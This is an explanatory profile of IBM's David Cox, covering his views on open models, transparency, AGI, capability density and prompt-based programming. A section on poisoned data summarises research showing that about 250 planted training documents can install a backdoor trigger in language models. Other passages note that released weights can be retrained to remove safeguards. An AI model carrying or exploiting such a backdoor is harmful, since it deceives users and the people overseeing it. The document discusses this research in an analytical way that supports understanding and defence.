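# David Cox's public views on open models, AI hype and AI risk

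## David Cox's work and the record of public statements

David Cox is an American neuroscientist who directs IBM's side of a joint research laboratory with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He also heads IBM's research on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before 2018 he was a professor at Harvard. In talks, interviews and essays, Cox argues that companies should disclose how they make their AI models, and that the pursuit of human-like machine intelligence is a distraction. He thinks of AI as a kind of software and wants governments to regulate its uses. Cox has direct experience building the kind of models he discusses, but also a possible bias, because IBM sells them.

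### From Harvard to IBM

Cox studied biology and psychology at Harvard and earned a doctorate in neuroscience at MIT, according to *David Cox*, an interview in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs* reported that by early 2018 he had spent eleven years at Harvard, first as a research fellow and then as an associate professor. He held appointments there in computer science, in molecular and cellular biology and at the Center for Brain Science.

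Cox studied vision in brains and machines. The dominant image-recognition programs of those years were convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of simple units that each process one small patch. The design looked familiar to Cox, who had studied biological vision for more than ten years. Researchers could also compare activity inside the networks with that of real neurons, and for a time the more capable networks matched the brain more closely. Later, the networks and the brain began to diverge again, as Cox told the journalist Ian Krietzberg in 2025.

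Cox's work left him with modest expectations of what brain research can do for AI. He compared a complete wiring diagram of a brain to an X-ray of a computer chip, saying that someone who did not already know a lot about chips would struggle to tell from the image what the chip does. He prefers to take hints from anatomy. For example, about twice as many connections run from the brain's higher areas down to the lower ones as run upward, the expected direction, and an engineer can try that arrangement without knowing exactly what it is for. He also credits laboratory work with a habit of strict testing, which he thinks AI needs because people so easily mistake fluent text for intelligence.

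Cox's interest in open software predates his job at IBM. Two widely used open-source tools began in his Harvard laboratory, according to *David D. Cox*, IBM Research's biography of him. Hyperopt automatically searches for good hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before a model starts learning, such as how large a step it takes at each correction. Triton, now called OpenAI Triton, helps programmers write fast code for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. Cox also co-founded several companies, including DeepHealth, a maker of medical-imaging AI that the radiology firm RadNet later bought.

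IBM and MIT announced the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab on 7 September 2017, with IBM promising $240 million over ten years. The founding announcement, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences republished, listed four lines of research: algorithms, the physics of AI (new hardware and quantum computing), applications in industry, and the economic benefits of AI and who gets them. MIT appointed the computer-vision researcher Antonio Torralba as its own director of the lab that month, according to MIT News' *New leadership for MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. IBM hired Cox, who was on leave from Harvard, in February 2018, so he was the lab's first IBM director but never its sole head.

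Eight years later, in IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, he explained why he went. He said that industry was already coming to dominate AI when he was a professor, because of the resources the research required, and that "it's gotten a million times worse since then". The lab offered a bridge between academia and industry, and he liked the idea of building something from nothing.

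Xconomy's *A Glimpse of A.I.’s Future* reported after the lab's first year that MIT researchers had submitted 186 proposals in response to its first call, and that its leaders had funded 49. By April 2026 the lab had funded more than 210 projects, which had led to over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, according to a joint announcement by MIT and IBM. These are the partners' own figures and measure the volume of research.

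"I wear two hats at IBM," Cox said in a 2023 podcast (transcript in YouTube Library's *IBM‑MIT Lab Builds AI Foundations*). He described his roles as director of the lab and, more recently, vice president in charge of building IBM's own large models. The downloadable Granite family came out of that work.

Sources give different titles for this second post. Cox (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. David Cox*, introduced himself to a US House subcommittee on 18 September 2025 as Vice President for Artificial Intelligence Models, and the author's note to an essay of January 2026 has the same title. The joint announcement of April 2026 calls him vice president of AI Foundations. That title also appears in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *David Cox*, a page from before the lab changed its name. IBM most likely changed the title around the turn of the year, and some pages were not updated right away; the company's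 own biography still has the old one. A conference biography, GOTOpia's *David D. Cox*, gives a third title, Director of Exploratory AI Research, without a date. MIT Technology Review's *David Cox*, a speaker page for the EmTech AI conference of 2026, describes his role most broadly, as leading "IBM's AI strategy". IBM's biography describes a narrower role, the development and training of its language models. The speaker page does not include any of the talk's content.

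The lab became the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab on 29 April 2026, the day *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (Sazinsky, 2026) was published. It now covers quantum computing and algorithms as well as AI. Cox stayed on as co-director with Aude Oliva of MIT. The AI part of the new programme includes "small, efficient, modular language model architectures", which is close to what Cox recommends to others.

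### The vocabulary

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns to process and produce language from very large amounts of text. In the basic form of training, a program repeatedly shows the model a stretch of text, has it guess the next piece, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the resulting numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, but they cannot tell which texts it was trained on just by looking at the weights. Cox has called weights provided without that information a "bag of numbers".

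LLMs are the best-known kind of foundation model, a large model that its makers train once on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. Cox explained the attraction in the 2023 podcast. Under the older method, people had to label examples by hand, and he said that data took 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an AI project. He used to say that the problem with automation was that it was too labour-intensive. A company would therefore build an AI system only where the return was large. A foundation model learns first from unlabelled data, and the user then needs only a few examples of the task, or none.

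An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A chatbot can suggest a correction to a program for the user to apply, but an agent can open the file, make the change, run the tests and try again. Its mistakes can therefore do damage before anyone has read them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Andrew Ng, founder of the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, defined it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can in the opening letter of *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026 from David Cox, Adji Bousso Dieng* (2026), an issue of the company's newsletter, The Batch. He complained that businesses that announce AGI's arrival usually set a much lower bar. He proposed a test in which a judge designs several days of remote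 work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking the calls, and the machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. Cox shares Ng's complaint about definitions, but he mainly doubts whether anyone should want AGI at all.

In discussions of AI, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nobody could undo such an outcome, unlike the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions or false statements that sound authoritative. When discussing such scenarios, Cox tends to call them "science fiction" or refer to the film *Terminator*.

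### What Cox said in 2018

Two interviews from the start of Cox's years at IBM show which of these opinions he already held. Xconomy, a Boston-area technology news site, opened its interview, *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs* (2018), with the reporter's remark that AI software was "still nowhere near the sophistication of human minds", and Cox's answers support it. He said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had done amazing things but lacked the understanding of the world that people take for granted. His example was that many image systems of the time seemed to identify a dog by detecting the texture of fur and guessing from that, without any understanding of what parts a dog has, how they may move, or what the animal might do next. On the second page of the interview, he said that the field was at a very early stage and that its heavy reliance on carefully labelled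 data was a serious handicap.

As a remedy, he favoured combining neural networks, which would learn from data, with older "symbolic" methods, which work with explicit concepts and logic and would do the reasoning. A year later he could point to a hybrid system built by a team that included researchers from the lab. It reached near-perfect accuracy on certain reasoning tasks about images and needed less training data than usual.

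The large advance came from a different approach. Cox said in 2023 that models had improved so much because self-supervised learning, which does not need labels, let researchers use far more data on far more powerful computers. He had also told Pesquisa FAPESP to expect breakthroughs within five years in doing more with less data. That forecast was half right. The user of a foundation model does need much less data, but only because its maker has used much more. His description of what AI lacked was fair for the image classifiers of 2018, but it does not carry over to the models of 2026.

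His statements about the purpose of AI have held up better. In an interview with Pesquisa FAPESP around the time of an IBM colloquium in São Paulo in 2018, he said that AI meant giving computers the ability to make decisions that help people, and that "the goal is not to replicate humans". A self-driving car can carry more cameras and sensors than a driver has eyes, so there is no need to teach it to drive as a person does. Asked about uploading a mind to a computer, he said the subject had come up during a talk he gave at the World Economic Forum in 2017 and that he had immediately dismissed it as "just Hollywood".

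Cox made some concessions in the interview that are easy to miss. He said that an intelligence exactly like ours "might be a long-term goal" and that researchers would love to have AI with human capabilities. He called uploading pure fiction, but he also said it is very far away, which allows that it could happen.

Cox repeated most of these views later. In 2025 he told Krietzberg that he wanted tools that make people more productive, and placed AI in a line of inventions that starts with the first rock someone used as a hammer. He still saw the brain as a source of inspiration but a poor blueprint. He was also still impatient with Hollywood, though now over runaway machines rather than uploaded minds. That is a bigger change than it may look, since a person can think mind uploading absurd and still worry about losing control of an AI system. He dropped his earlier concession about a long-term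 goal, and was now "not sure" he wanted everything that comes with human intelligence, in particular an independent entity with goals of its own. He also called less for wholly new paradigms once the existing one had produced the models he was now in charge of building.

### Who published what

Much of the record comes from IBM. The 2023 podcast is an episode of *Smart Talks with IBM*, which the company makes with Pushkin Industries and iHeartRadio, and IBM states on the episode page that it is a paid advertisement. The series reran the conversation a year later as IBM's *Transformations in AI*, with the same notice and a disclaimer that the conversations don't necessarily represent IBM's positions. The disclaimer is odd for an interview that IBM paid for with one of its own vice presidents, and it doesn't help readers separate Cox's views from the company's. The episode explains well how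 foundation models work, but it is a poor source for a fair comparison with IBM's competitors.

Cox gave the September 2025 congressional testimony for IBM, and "we" in it refers to the company. The policy recommendations are IBM's, though they agree with what he says elsewhere. The IBM Research interview dates from about a week after the lab's new agreement, and the interviewer, a colleague, is friendly. It is Cox's most recent long statement and in places his most personal (he plays jazz piano, and some days it "feels like an exorcism").

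Cox's essay in The Batch also has its own page, titled *Open Source Wins*. DeepLearning.AI dates the issue 2 January 2026, and *Readers’ highest hopes for AI in 2026, Part One*, a companion newsletter, also places it in New Year's week. Cox wrote the essay under his own name for an outside publisher, but he still mentioned his employer favorably, citing IBM's first place in a transparency ranking.

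Three other outlets are less closely tied to IBM. VentureBeat's *IBM wants to teach AI the language of your business* covers a talk Cox gave in 2024 at VentureBeat's own conference, VB Transform, and quotes nobody else. The podcast *The Neuron* released its interview with Cox, *Why IBM Wants AI to Be Boring*, on 13 January 2026. The accompanying newsletter, *IBM asks why we even need AGI (they have a solution)*, contains his bluntest remarks on AGI. It carries no sponsorship notice, but parts of it read like a brochure, recommending one IBM product after another with links.

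Krietzberg's interview is the best. He recorded it at the HumanX conference in Las Vegas, and The Deep View's *Tools, not gods* (2025) gives the release date as 1 April 2025. The long transcript shows what Cox was responding to each time. The interview's weakness is that the two men largely agree. Krietzberg called the idea of AGI "dubious" before he asked Cox about it, so he did not challenge Cox's most disputable opinion.

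In 2018, Xconomy asked Cox whether some critics were right that IBM was good at marketing but not very innovative in AI. He didn't quite answer the question, but pointed to the partnership with MIT as a sign of how seriously IBM took openness, and said he hoped other researchers would judge the lab by "what we produce and discover".

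## What Cox means by an open model, and the case for it

AI companies use the word "open" for several arrangements. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text and receive an answer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the licence determines what they may do with it. Some licences restrict commercial use, while permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 let people use, change and sell the model more or less as they like. A developer can also disclose the training data and methods, and accept improvements from outsiders, as open-source software projects do.

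Cox wants all of this, but a developer can offer one part without the others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes openness, meaning public access to at least the weights, from transparency, meaning public access to information. Writer, an American firm that sells AI to businesses, ranked second of 13 companies for transparency without releasing its weights, while Alibaba and DeepSeek released theirs and ranked in the bottom half.

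### The 2024 complaint and InstructLab

In his 2024 talk at VB Transform, which VentureBeat reported, Cox called open LLMs "fantastic" but compared some of them to a binary, the form of a program that a computer can run but a person can't easily read. He said outsiders would find such a "bag of numbers" hard or impossible to reproduce. He also complained that some companies released new generations "whenever they feel like it" and that some never updated a model at all. He said successful open-source projects release on a schedule, fix security flaws regularly, and change little enough between versions for outsiders to add small improvements.

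Outside contributions are the hardest of these to carry over to AI. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can send the maintainers a few changed lines of code to review. A model's weights have no equivalent lines, because any one fact or skill depends on a great many numbers that also affect everything else the model does.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat designed InstructLab to get around this by having people contribute training data instead. The project kept a taxonomy, a branching list of knowledge and skills. A contributor would find the branch where the model was weak and add a few simple examples or a relevant document. A "teacher" model would then generate many more examples of the same kind, and the developers would train the model on those. Cox said the process could take a day, compared with about a year for an ordinary release.

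InstructLab does not seem to have become the way outsiders improve Granite. In *granite-4.2-30b*, the Hugging Face user bboyk reposted IBM's model card, the published description of the largest Granite 4.2 model. The card lists four sources of fine-tuning data: public datasets, synthetic data that IBM generated, recordings of agents at work, and selected human writing. It does not list contributions through InstructLab.

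### The arguments for open development

Cox made his fullest case in the essay for The Batch. He starts with the 1990s, when Linux and other open software challenged the dominant proprietary systems. By his account, Microsoft gave away copies of Windows in developing markets to keep Linux from gaining a foothold. He sees the same tactic in AI companies that give models away while withholding the training data and capping the revenue a user may earn. He also made the comparison on the podcast, where he said, according to The Neuron, "Microsoft wanted Windows to run the internet. Can you imagine?"

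The analogy is good for showing that a free product need not be open, but weaker for showing what disclosure makes possible. A programmer can rebuild Linux from its source code on an ordinary computer. Granite 3.0 8B, a small model by today's standards, took about 832,000 hours of processing on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the *IBM Transparency Report*, which contains IBM's answers to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Few organisations could repeat that, even with complete instructions.

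Cox also argues that open models help avoid lock-in. He writes that nobody wants to depend on a proprietary model behind an API once it has become critical infrastructure. The owner of such a model can raise its price or withdraw it. This is a sound reason to want downloadable weights and a permissive licence, but avoiding lock-in doesn't require disclosed training data. A company that has DeepSeek's weights can keep running them even if it knows little about how they were produced.

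Disclosure matters more for customization. Cox says an open model is easier to adapt because the user knows something about how it was made. In the 2024 talk he argued that LLMs contain very little of companies' private knowledge, and that the usual remedy, looking up relevant documents and adding them to each question, doesn't make full use of that knowledge. He wants companies to choose an open base model, turn their own data into a form suitable for training, and then deploy the result. A company that did this would have good reason to ask what the base model already contained.

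He also wants AI that nobody owns and that "doesn't represent the values of only one company". Downloadable weights partly achieve this, since a university or a government can retrain a model to suit its own purposes. But outsiders would have a say in the original model only if its developers accepted contributions on the scale InstructLab was supposed to allow.

Cox's last argument is that China and the United States do not trust each other's models, and that Europe trusts neither. A developer could poison a model by training it on compromised data. "Genuinely open development solves that", he says, because everyone would know what the training sets were and how the developer obtained them. This argument depends on disclosed data more than any of his others, and he overstates it the most.

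### DeepSeek as evidence

In 2025 Cox found support for his case in the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model performed well at a reportedly low cost. *DeepSeek shows there's room for more AI players*, an article by Brodsky on IBM's own site, quotes him as saying that great models don't take "billions and billions of dollars". He thought OpenAI and Google had a smaller lead than they liked people to believe, because ideas spread and researchers change jobs. He praised DeepSeek's method of reducing the memory a model needs while it runs, but he also saw "rough edges", including concerns about safety alignment (training a model to behave safely) and a weaker ability to use other software.

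Xia "Ben" Hu, a computer scientist at Rice University, was more cautious in the same article. DeepSeek had a large fund behind it and tens of thousands of graphics processors, which he called a major barrier for many smaller startups. He thought DeepSeek had reduced the large companies' advantage in algorithms and data, but not in computing power or distribution.

Cox had already conceded part of this. He said that developers still need "serious infrastructure" and that $5 million would not buy a top-tier model overnight, though he thought well-funded startups and midsized companies could compete. IBM's costs support him on small models. The company told Stanford that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, including experiments and data processing. But Hu's point was about the cost of competing with the largest models, and the Granite figure is weak evidence of that.

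DeepSeek is also poor evidence for open development. It released its weights, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave it 32 points out of 100, and Alibaba 26. Cox's essay cites the same index in IBM's favour, but a few sentences later praises developers in China for "walking the walk".

### Granite by Cox's own standard

IBM announced Granite 4.0 on 2 October 2025, according to C# Corner's *IBM Unveils Granite 4.0*. The models in the family, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, eventually ranged from 350 million to 32 billion weights. IBM published machine-readable disclosures with them. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* presents these disclosures as a first step towards a "bill of materials" for AI, like the parts list for a manufactured product.

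Granite also gained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, after a months-long external audit of IBM's development process. IBM called Granite the only open language model family with this certification. In TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, the certification body more cautiously called IBM "one of the first" open-source providers to qualify. The certificate is useful evidence of orderly management, but it doesn't certify that a particular model behaves well.

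Granite 4.1 followed on 29 April 2026, in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion weights, and Granite 4.2 on 25 August in the same sizes. Both have the Apache licence. The newer version adds step-by-step reasoning for use in agents, according to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*. IBM made three releases in eleven months, so Cox's complaint about developers who never update their models hardly applies to it. It did less well at the gradual improvement Cox described, because Granite 4.0 combined two kinds of network, but for 4.1 the company returned to a more conventional design and trained the models from scratch. Granite 4.2 comes closer, since it builds on the 4.1 base models.

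Cox claimed too much about training data when he said in 2024, "We release fully everything that's in the model." Red Hat similarly wrote that IBM had released the training data for the first Granite model, but what followed was a breakdown of the datasets. IBM told Stanford that licensing restrictions prevent it from distributing the training data to the general public. It does name the datasets, link to the public ones, and publish a recipe for filtering web pages as it did. Some datasets that IBM put together itself are not public.

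So IBM mostly describes its data, and it has described less for its newest models. Its technical paper for Granite 3.0 lists datasets over nine pages. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives only categories of data and their shares. The data for the first and largest phase of training, for example, was about 59 percent CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and 20 percent computer code. The model card, IBM's *Granite-4.1-30B-Base*, describes all the training data as "a mix of open source and proprietary data".

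In the model card for Granite 4.2, IBM promises a full list of datasets on the code-sharing site GitHub. When Kili Technology's *Data Story* examined the model on 9 September 2026, two weeks after its release, the GitHub folder held only a notice that the files were in preparation. Kili sells data-labelling services and is not a neutral auditor, but it quotes the notice directly. It also credits IBM with releasing a large part of the data, nearly a trillion tokens (word fragments) of machine-written code. Most of the fine-tuning data remained private. At that date, Granite 4.2 was a well-documented open-weight model but did not yet meet Cox's standard for open development.

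### What the score of 95 measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Two researchers score every answer independently, and the company can then respond. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers had made the indicators stricter. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 over the same period.

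IBM earned all 34 points for resources. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data and the only one to release code for both training and running its model. These disclosures support Cox's claim that IBM tells the public more than its competitors do.

However, the score applies to Granite 3.3, and several of IBM's answers concern the older 3.0. The Neuron attributed the score to Granite 4.0, which the index did not assess. A point also does not always mean that the public can see what the indicator covers. IBM received one point for outside access to its training data because an auditing firm had access, and another for saying that a contract prevented it from disclosing what it paid a data supplier. The indicator on whether outsiders could replicate the data did not require developers to provide anything about datasets they had made internally.

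IBM also wrote its own report. Wan and colleagues found that reports prepared by companies scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. They attribute this mainly to companies supplying information that outsiders could not have found, though the more secretive companies may also have been less willing to take part. No company, including IBM, disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good result comes from the model having already seen the questions.

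### Poisoned data

A finding from October 2025 challenges the claim that openness solves poisoning. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models on data that included planted documents. About 250 were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen phrase, which in this case made the model produce gibberish. Roughly the same number worked for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the larger ones were trained on far more text. The experiment did not establish that the same number would produce more dangerous behaviour, or that the pattern holds for much larger models.

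Still, it shows that a list of sources guarantees little. IBM trained Granite 4.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, several trillion of them from web pages that strangers wrote. Knowing that 59 percent of a training phase came from CommonCrawl does not help a buyer find 250 bad documents in it. Publishing the full data would not prevent an attack, but it would help more afterward, because investigators who already suspected a particular phrase could search for it.

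Disclosure is also incomplete when one model generates training data for another. IBM told Stanford that it had used Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Microsoft's Phi to produce some of Granite's training examples. Neither company published the training data for those models, so outsiders can trace the examples to the two models but not to the data behind them.

Openness makes some kinds of tampering harder. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 files cryptographically, so users can check that a downloaded copy is the one IBM released. A government worried about a foreign developer's intentions would also prefer a list of datasets to no list. But it would have to trust the developer that the list was complete, and Cox says the countries lack trust.

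### Weights that nobody can recall

The strongest argument against releasing weights is that the decision is permanent. A company that sells access through an API can correct a dangerous model or switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the old version, and the freedom to customize that Cox values also lets them retrain it to remove its safeguards. Cox does not address this in his essay.

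IBM has little control over Granite after releasing it. In its card for the Granite 4.1 base model, IBM warns that the model has had no safety alignment and may produce problematic outputs, recommends using it with a separate IBM model that detects risks, and urges people to act "with ethical intentions". IBM also pays up to $100,000 to people who report flaws in Granite, but a fix helps only those who install it. The risk is probably acceptable for models as small as Granite, since criminals can find more capable ones elsewhere. The objection becomes more serious as open models improve, and Cox hopes that open AI will win altogether.

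The Republican chairs of two House committees have raised a different worry, which The Record reported in November 2026 in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They considered the spread of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. Companies were choosing the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize, much as Cox would have predicted. But the chairs also warned that removing them later would take years. If that's right, downloadable weights protect a customer from the supplier's decisions without making it easy to change suppliers. The chairs' remedies included building up American open models, which IBM would stand to gain from.

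### IBM's commercial interest

IBM acknowledges that openness helps its business. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* calls transparency one of Granite's "selling points from the beginning". Cox said of DeepSeek's rise that "it's actually a good thing for us". Wan and colleagues found that the three most transparent companies all sold mainly to businesses. They suggest this is because a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and wants to know more about it. IBM can give Granite away and still earn money from the software and consulting that go with it.

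Cox's arguments can still be right if IBM profits from disclosure, and the profit gives IBM a reason to keep disclosing. But IBM's commercial interest complicates his complaint about rivals who give away models to stop anyone else from gaining ground, since IBM gives away models too. Cox says the difference is that IBM discloses what went into its models. The delay in listing the datasets for Granite 4.2 therefore hurts his case more than it would hurt a company that had never promised disclosure.

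## Where Cox thinks AI is overhyped, and where not

Cox expects AI to change work about as much as telecommunications and earth-moving machines did. But he thinks people overrate the intelligence behind fluent text, the advantage a company gains by building the largest model, and written prompts as a way of programming. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Fluent text and intelligence

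ELIZA, an early chatbot, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that their brother was angry with them, it asked why their brother was angry. This required only a simple template, not any knowledge of brothers or anger. Cox told Krietzberg that people at the time thought its developers had cracked intelligence, and changed their minds once they got used to it. He worries that people who meet a new system can't tell whether it is a real advance or "an Eliza thing".

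His explanation is that we expect intelligence "to come all in one package". People who speak fluently about a subject usually know something about it, so listeners treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. But a language model can write well and still get its facts or reasoning wrong. In his 2023 interview for Smart Talks with IBM, Cox said he had asked ChatGPT for his biography. It began correctly with his post at the MIT lab, but then said, in the same authoritative tone, that he was born and educated in Britain and had won several British awards.

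If one ability doesn't imply another, a model's silly mistake is also weak evidence about what else it can do. Over-attribution is a bigger danger in conversation, where the user has only an impression to go on, than in work that someone can test. Running a program, for example, shows whether it works, regardless of how well its author writes.

Cox thinks LLMs are more than larger versions of ELIZA. He told Krietzberg that some features of transformers, the network design behind LLMs, feel similar to how information flows in brains. People once compared the mind to hydraulics and later to steam engines. Cox thinks the comparison with neural networks goes deeper, though some of his colleagues tell him he is fooling himself.

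Krietzberg asked whether developers should stop chatbots from saying "I". Cox saw nothing intrinsically wrong with the word, but calling a chatbot "he" or "she" made him nervous, because he thinks of it as an "it" and could not see what it would mean for it to have a gender. He suggested that companies always label AI as AI, and that schools teach children to judge AI much as they now teach them to see through advertisements.

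Labels that identify AI are becoming more useful as AI-generated images get harder to recognize. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research group's running list of findings, US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time for models released since 2025, which is close to chance. Even when a label tells people they are dealing with AI, they may still trust it too much, much as Cox has whole conversations with his dog although he is quite sure she doesn't understand much of them.

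Cox also has doubts about how developers program agents, which is often by writing a character for the model to play, such as an experienced software developer with a short life story. He had seen one prompt offering the model a million dollars for success, and another that included the dying android's speech from *Blade Runner* so that the agent would hand over its information properly before it finished. "What are we doing here?" he asked. He conceded that role-play might be reasonable, given the statistics of all the human text the models were trained on. But as a former computer science professor, he didn't love solving every problem that way.

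### Capability density

In May 2026 Cox told IBM Research that language models become more "capability dense" at a predictable pace, meaning that they can do more for their size, measured by number of weights. In his example, a model with 7 billion weights can now do what took 70 billion a year earlier. If the trend held for another year, a model with 0.7 billion would be enough, and it would run easily on a phone. At that tenfold yearly reduction, the necessary size halves about every 3.6 months.

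Cox's figure is close to the published estimate. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve that predicts how well a model of that kind would score at any size. They used the curve to calculate other models' density, which is the size a reference model would need to match a model's test score, divided by that model's actual size. A model with 7 billion weights that scores like a 14-billion reference model has a density of 2. Among 29 open base models, on five common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. That is about twelvefold a year, slightly more than Cox's figure.

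For example, Mistral released a model with 7 billion weights in September 2023, and four months later MiniCPM matched it with 2.4 billion. Xiao and colleagues found that the usual methods of shrinking large models tended to lower density, so those methods don't explain the gains. They also warn that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. Like IBM, they have an interest in the result, because their team also develops the MiniCPM models, according to Tsinghua University, where half of them work.

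Independent evidence on cost also supports this. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about five to ten each year for frontier models. Epoch AI calculated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

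The step from 7 billion weights to 0.7 billion is harder to defend, because facts take up space. A model can learn to reason better, but it can't work out what year a particular university contest began. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. If knowledge compressed as reasoning does, newer models should have beaten older ones of the same size by an extra 1.29 percentage points each month. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, the actual monthly gain was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

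Li cites an estimate from earlier research that a model can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights can hold 17.5 to 35 gigabytes of facts and one with 0.7 billion can hold 175 to 350 megabytes, a gap too large for better training to close.

A small model can look facts up, which is enough for many office tasks, but it has to search for the right thing. Cox made this point about people with smartphones when he told Krietzberg that "I need to know what I'm looking for".

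In 2023, Cox made a different argument for small models that doesn't depend on the density trend. A Stanford group had trained a model with 2.7 billion weights on biomedical literature alone, and it answered biomedical questions better than some models with about 100 billion. Cox compared this to asking an expert instead of the smartest person you know. He thought customers should choose a model that fits the task instead of using "one giant sledgehammer model" for everything, partly to save energy. This is good advice for a company with a narrow, stable task. The density trend weakens it a little, since a small general model released a year later may outperform the specialized one.

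### What a short lead is worth

Capability density leads Cox to think that competing to build the largest models eventually becomes "foolish", because winning is expensive, the lead is "ephemeral", and smaller models will soon do the same work at a far lower price.

Closed models have only a short lead. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Other estimates are longer. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't easily prepare a model for a private test, so the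 longer estimate is probably more accurate for ordinary use. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using any single number because it doesn't show which capabilities the open models have matched.

Measuring the lag in months can also understate the difference in ability. The four-month lag Epoch reported corresponded to eight points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

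The models closest behind the leaders are also large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to the investor Tunguz (2026), nearly a hundred times as many as the largest Granite 4.2 model. A company can stay within a few months of the frontier, but only by building at enormous scale too.

A lead of a few months can matter a great deal. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, reported that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed, both in April 2026. It estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders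 who had the stronger models first could use those months to find and repair flaws, and the repairs last even after open-weight models catch up.

*Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* draws nearly the opposite lesson from Cox's. If a fixed level of ability can't protect a company's market for long, the company has to keep advancing. The frontier has moved quickly, rising 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues note that much recent progress was possible only with more expensive models.

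Cox's conclusion therefore suits both IBM, which sells affordable models to businesses, and most of its customers. But it is flawed as advice to the whole industry, because smaller models would have much less to catch up with if every company stopped building the largest ones.

### From prompts to programs

Cox has a better case when he complains about prompts. A chapter he guest-coauthored in *AI Value Creators* (Thomas, Zikopoulos and Soule, 2025) describes how people build with LLMs today as "incoherent" and "messy". In the IBM Research interview, he listed what developers lose when their program is a prompt, including consistency, formal guarantees and encapsulation (hiding a component's inner workings behind a fixed interface). They also can't reliably move a prompt between models, because nobody can specify how the models differ.

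IBM's answer is generative computing, which treats an LLM as one part of an ordinary program, with defined inputs, outputs and checks. *Back to Basics*, a September 2025 post on the project's website, compares it with two older styles. In imperative computing, a programmer writes every step, as in software that calculates a bank balance. In inductive computing, a model learns the steps from examples, as in software that labels photographs. An LLM also learns from examples, but it can then follow new instructions.

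The post has no byline. TipRanks' *This is how IBM is changing the way we interact with AI* attributes the contrast between imperative and inductive computing to Cox, but TipRanks is an investor-news site, so this is weak evidence that he wrote the post.

Mellea, an open-source Python library, puts the idea into practice. Its lead developers, Nathan Fulton and Hendrik Strobelt, told IBM Research that it follows a pattern they call instruct-validate-repair. Suppose an employee asks how many days of leave carry over to next year. The program finds the company's leave policy, gives it to the model, and requires that the policy support every claim in the answer. The model writes that five days carry over and that a manager can approve more. A check compares both claims with the policy and finds nothing about managers. The program returns the answer to the model with the reason it failed, and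 the model writes a new one without the claim about managers. The employee sees only the new answer. If several attempts fail, the program can send the question to a person.

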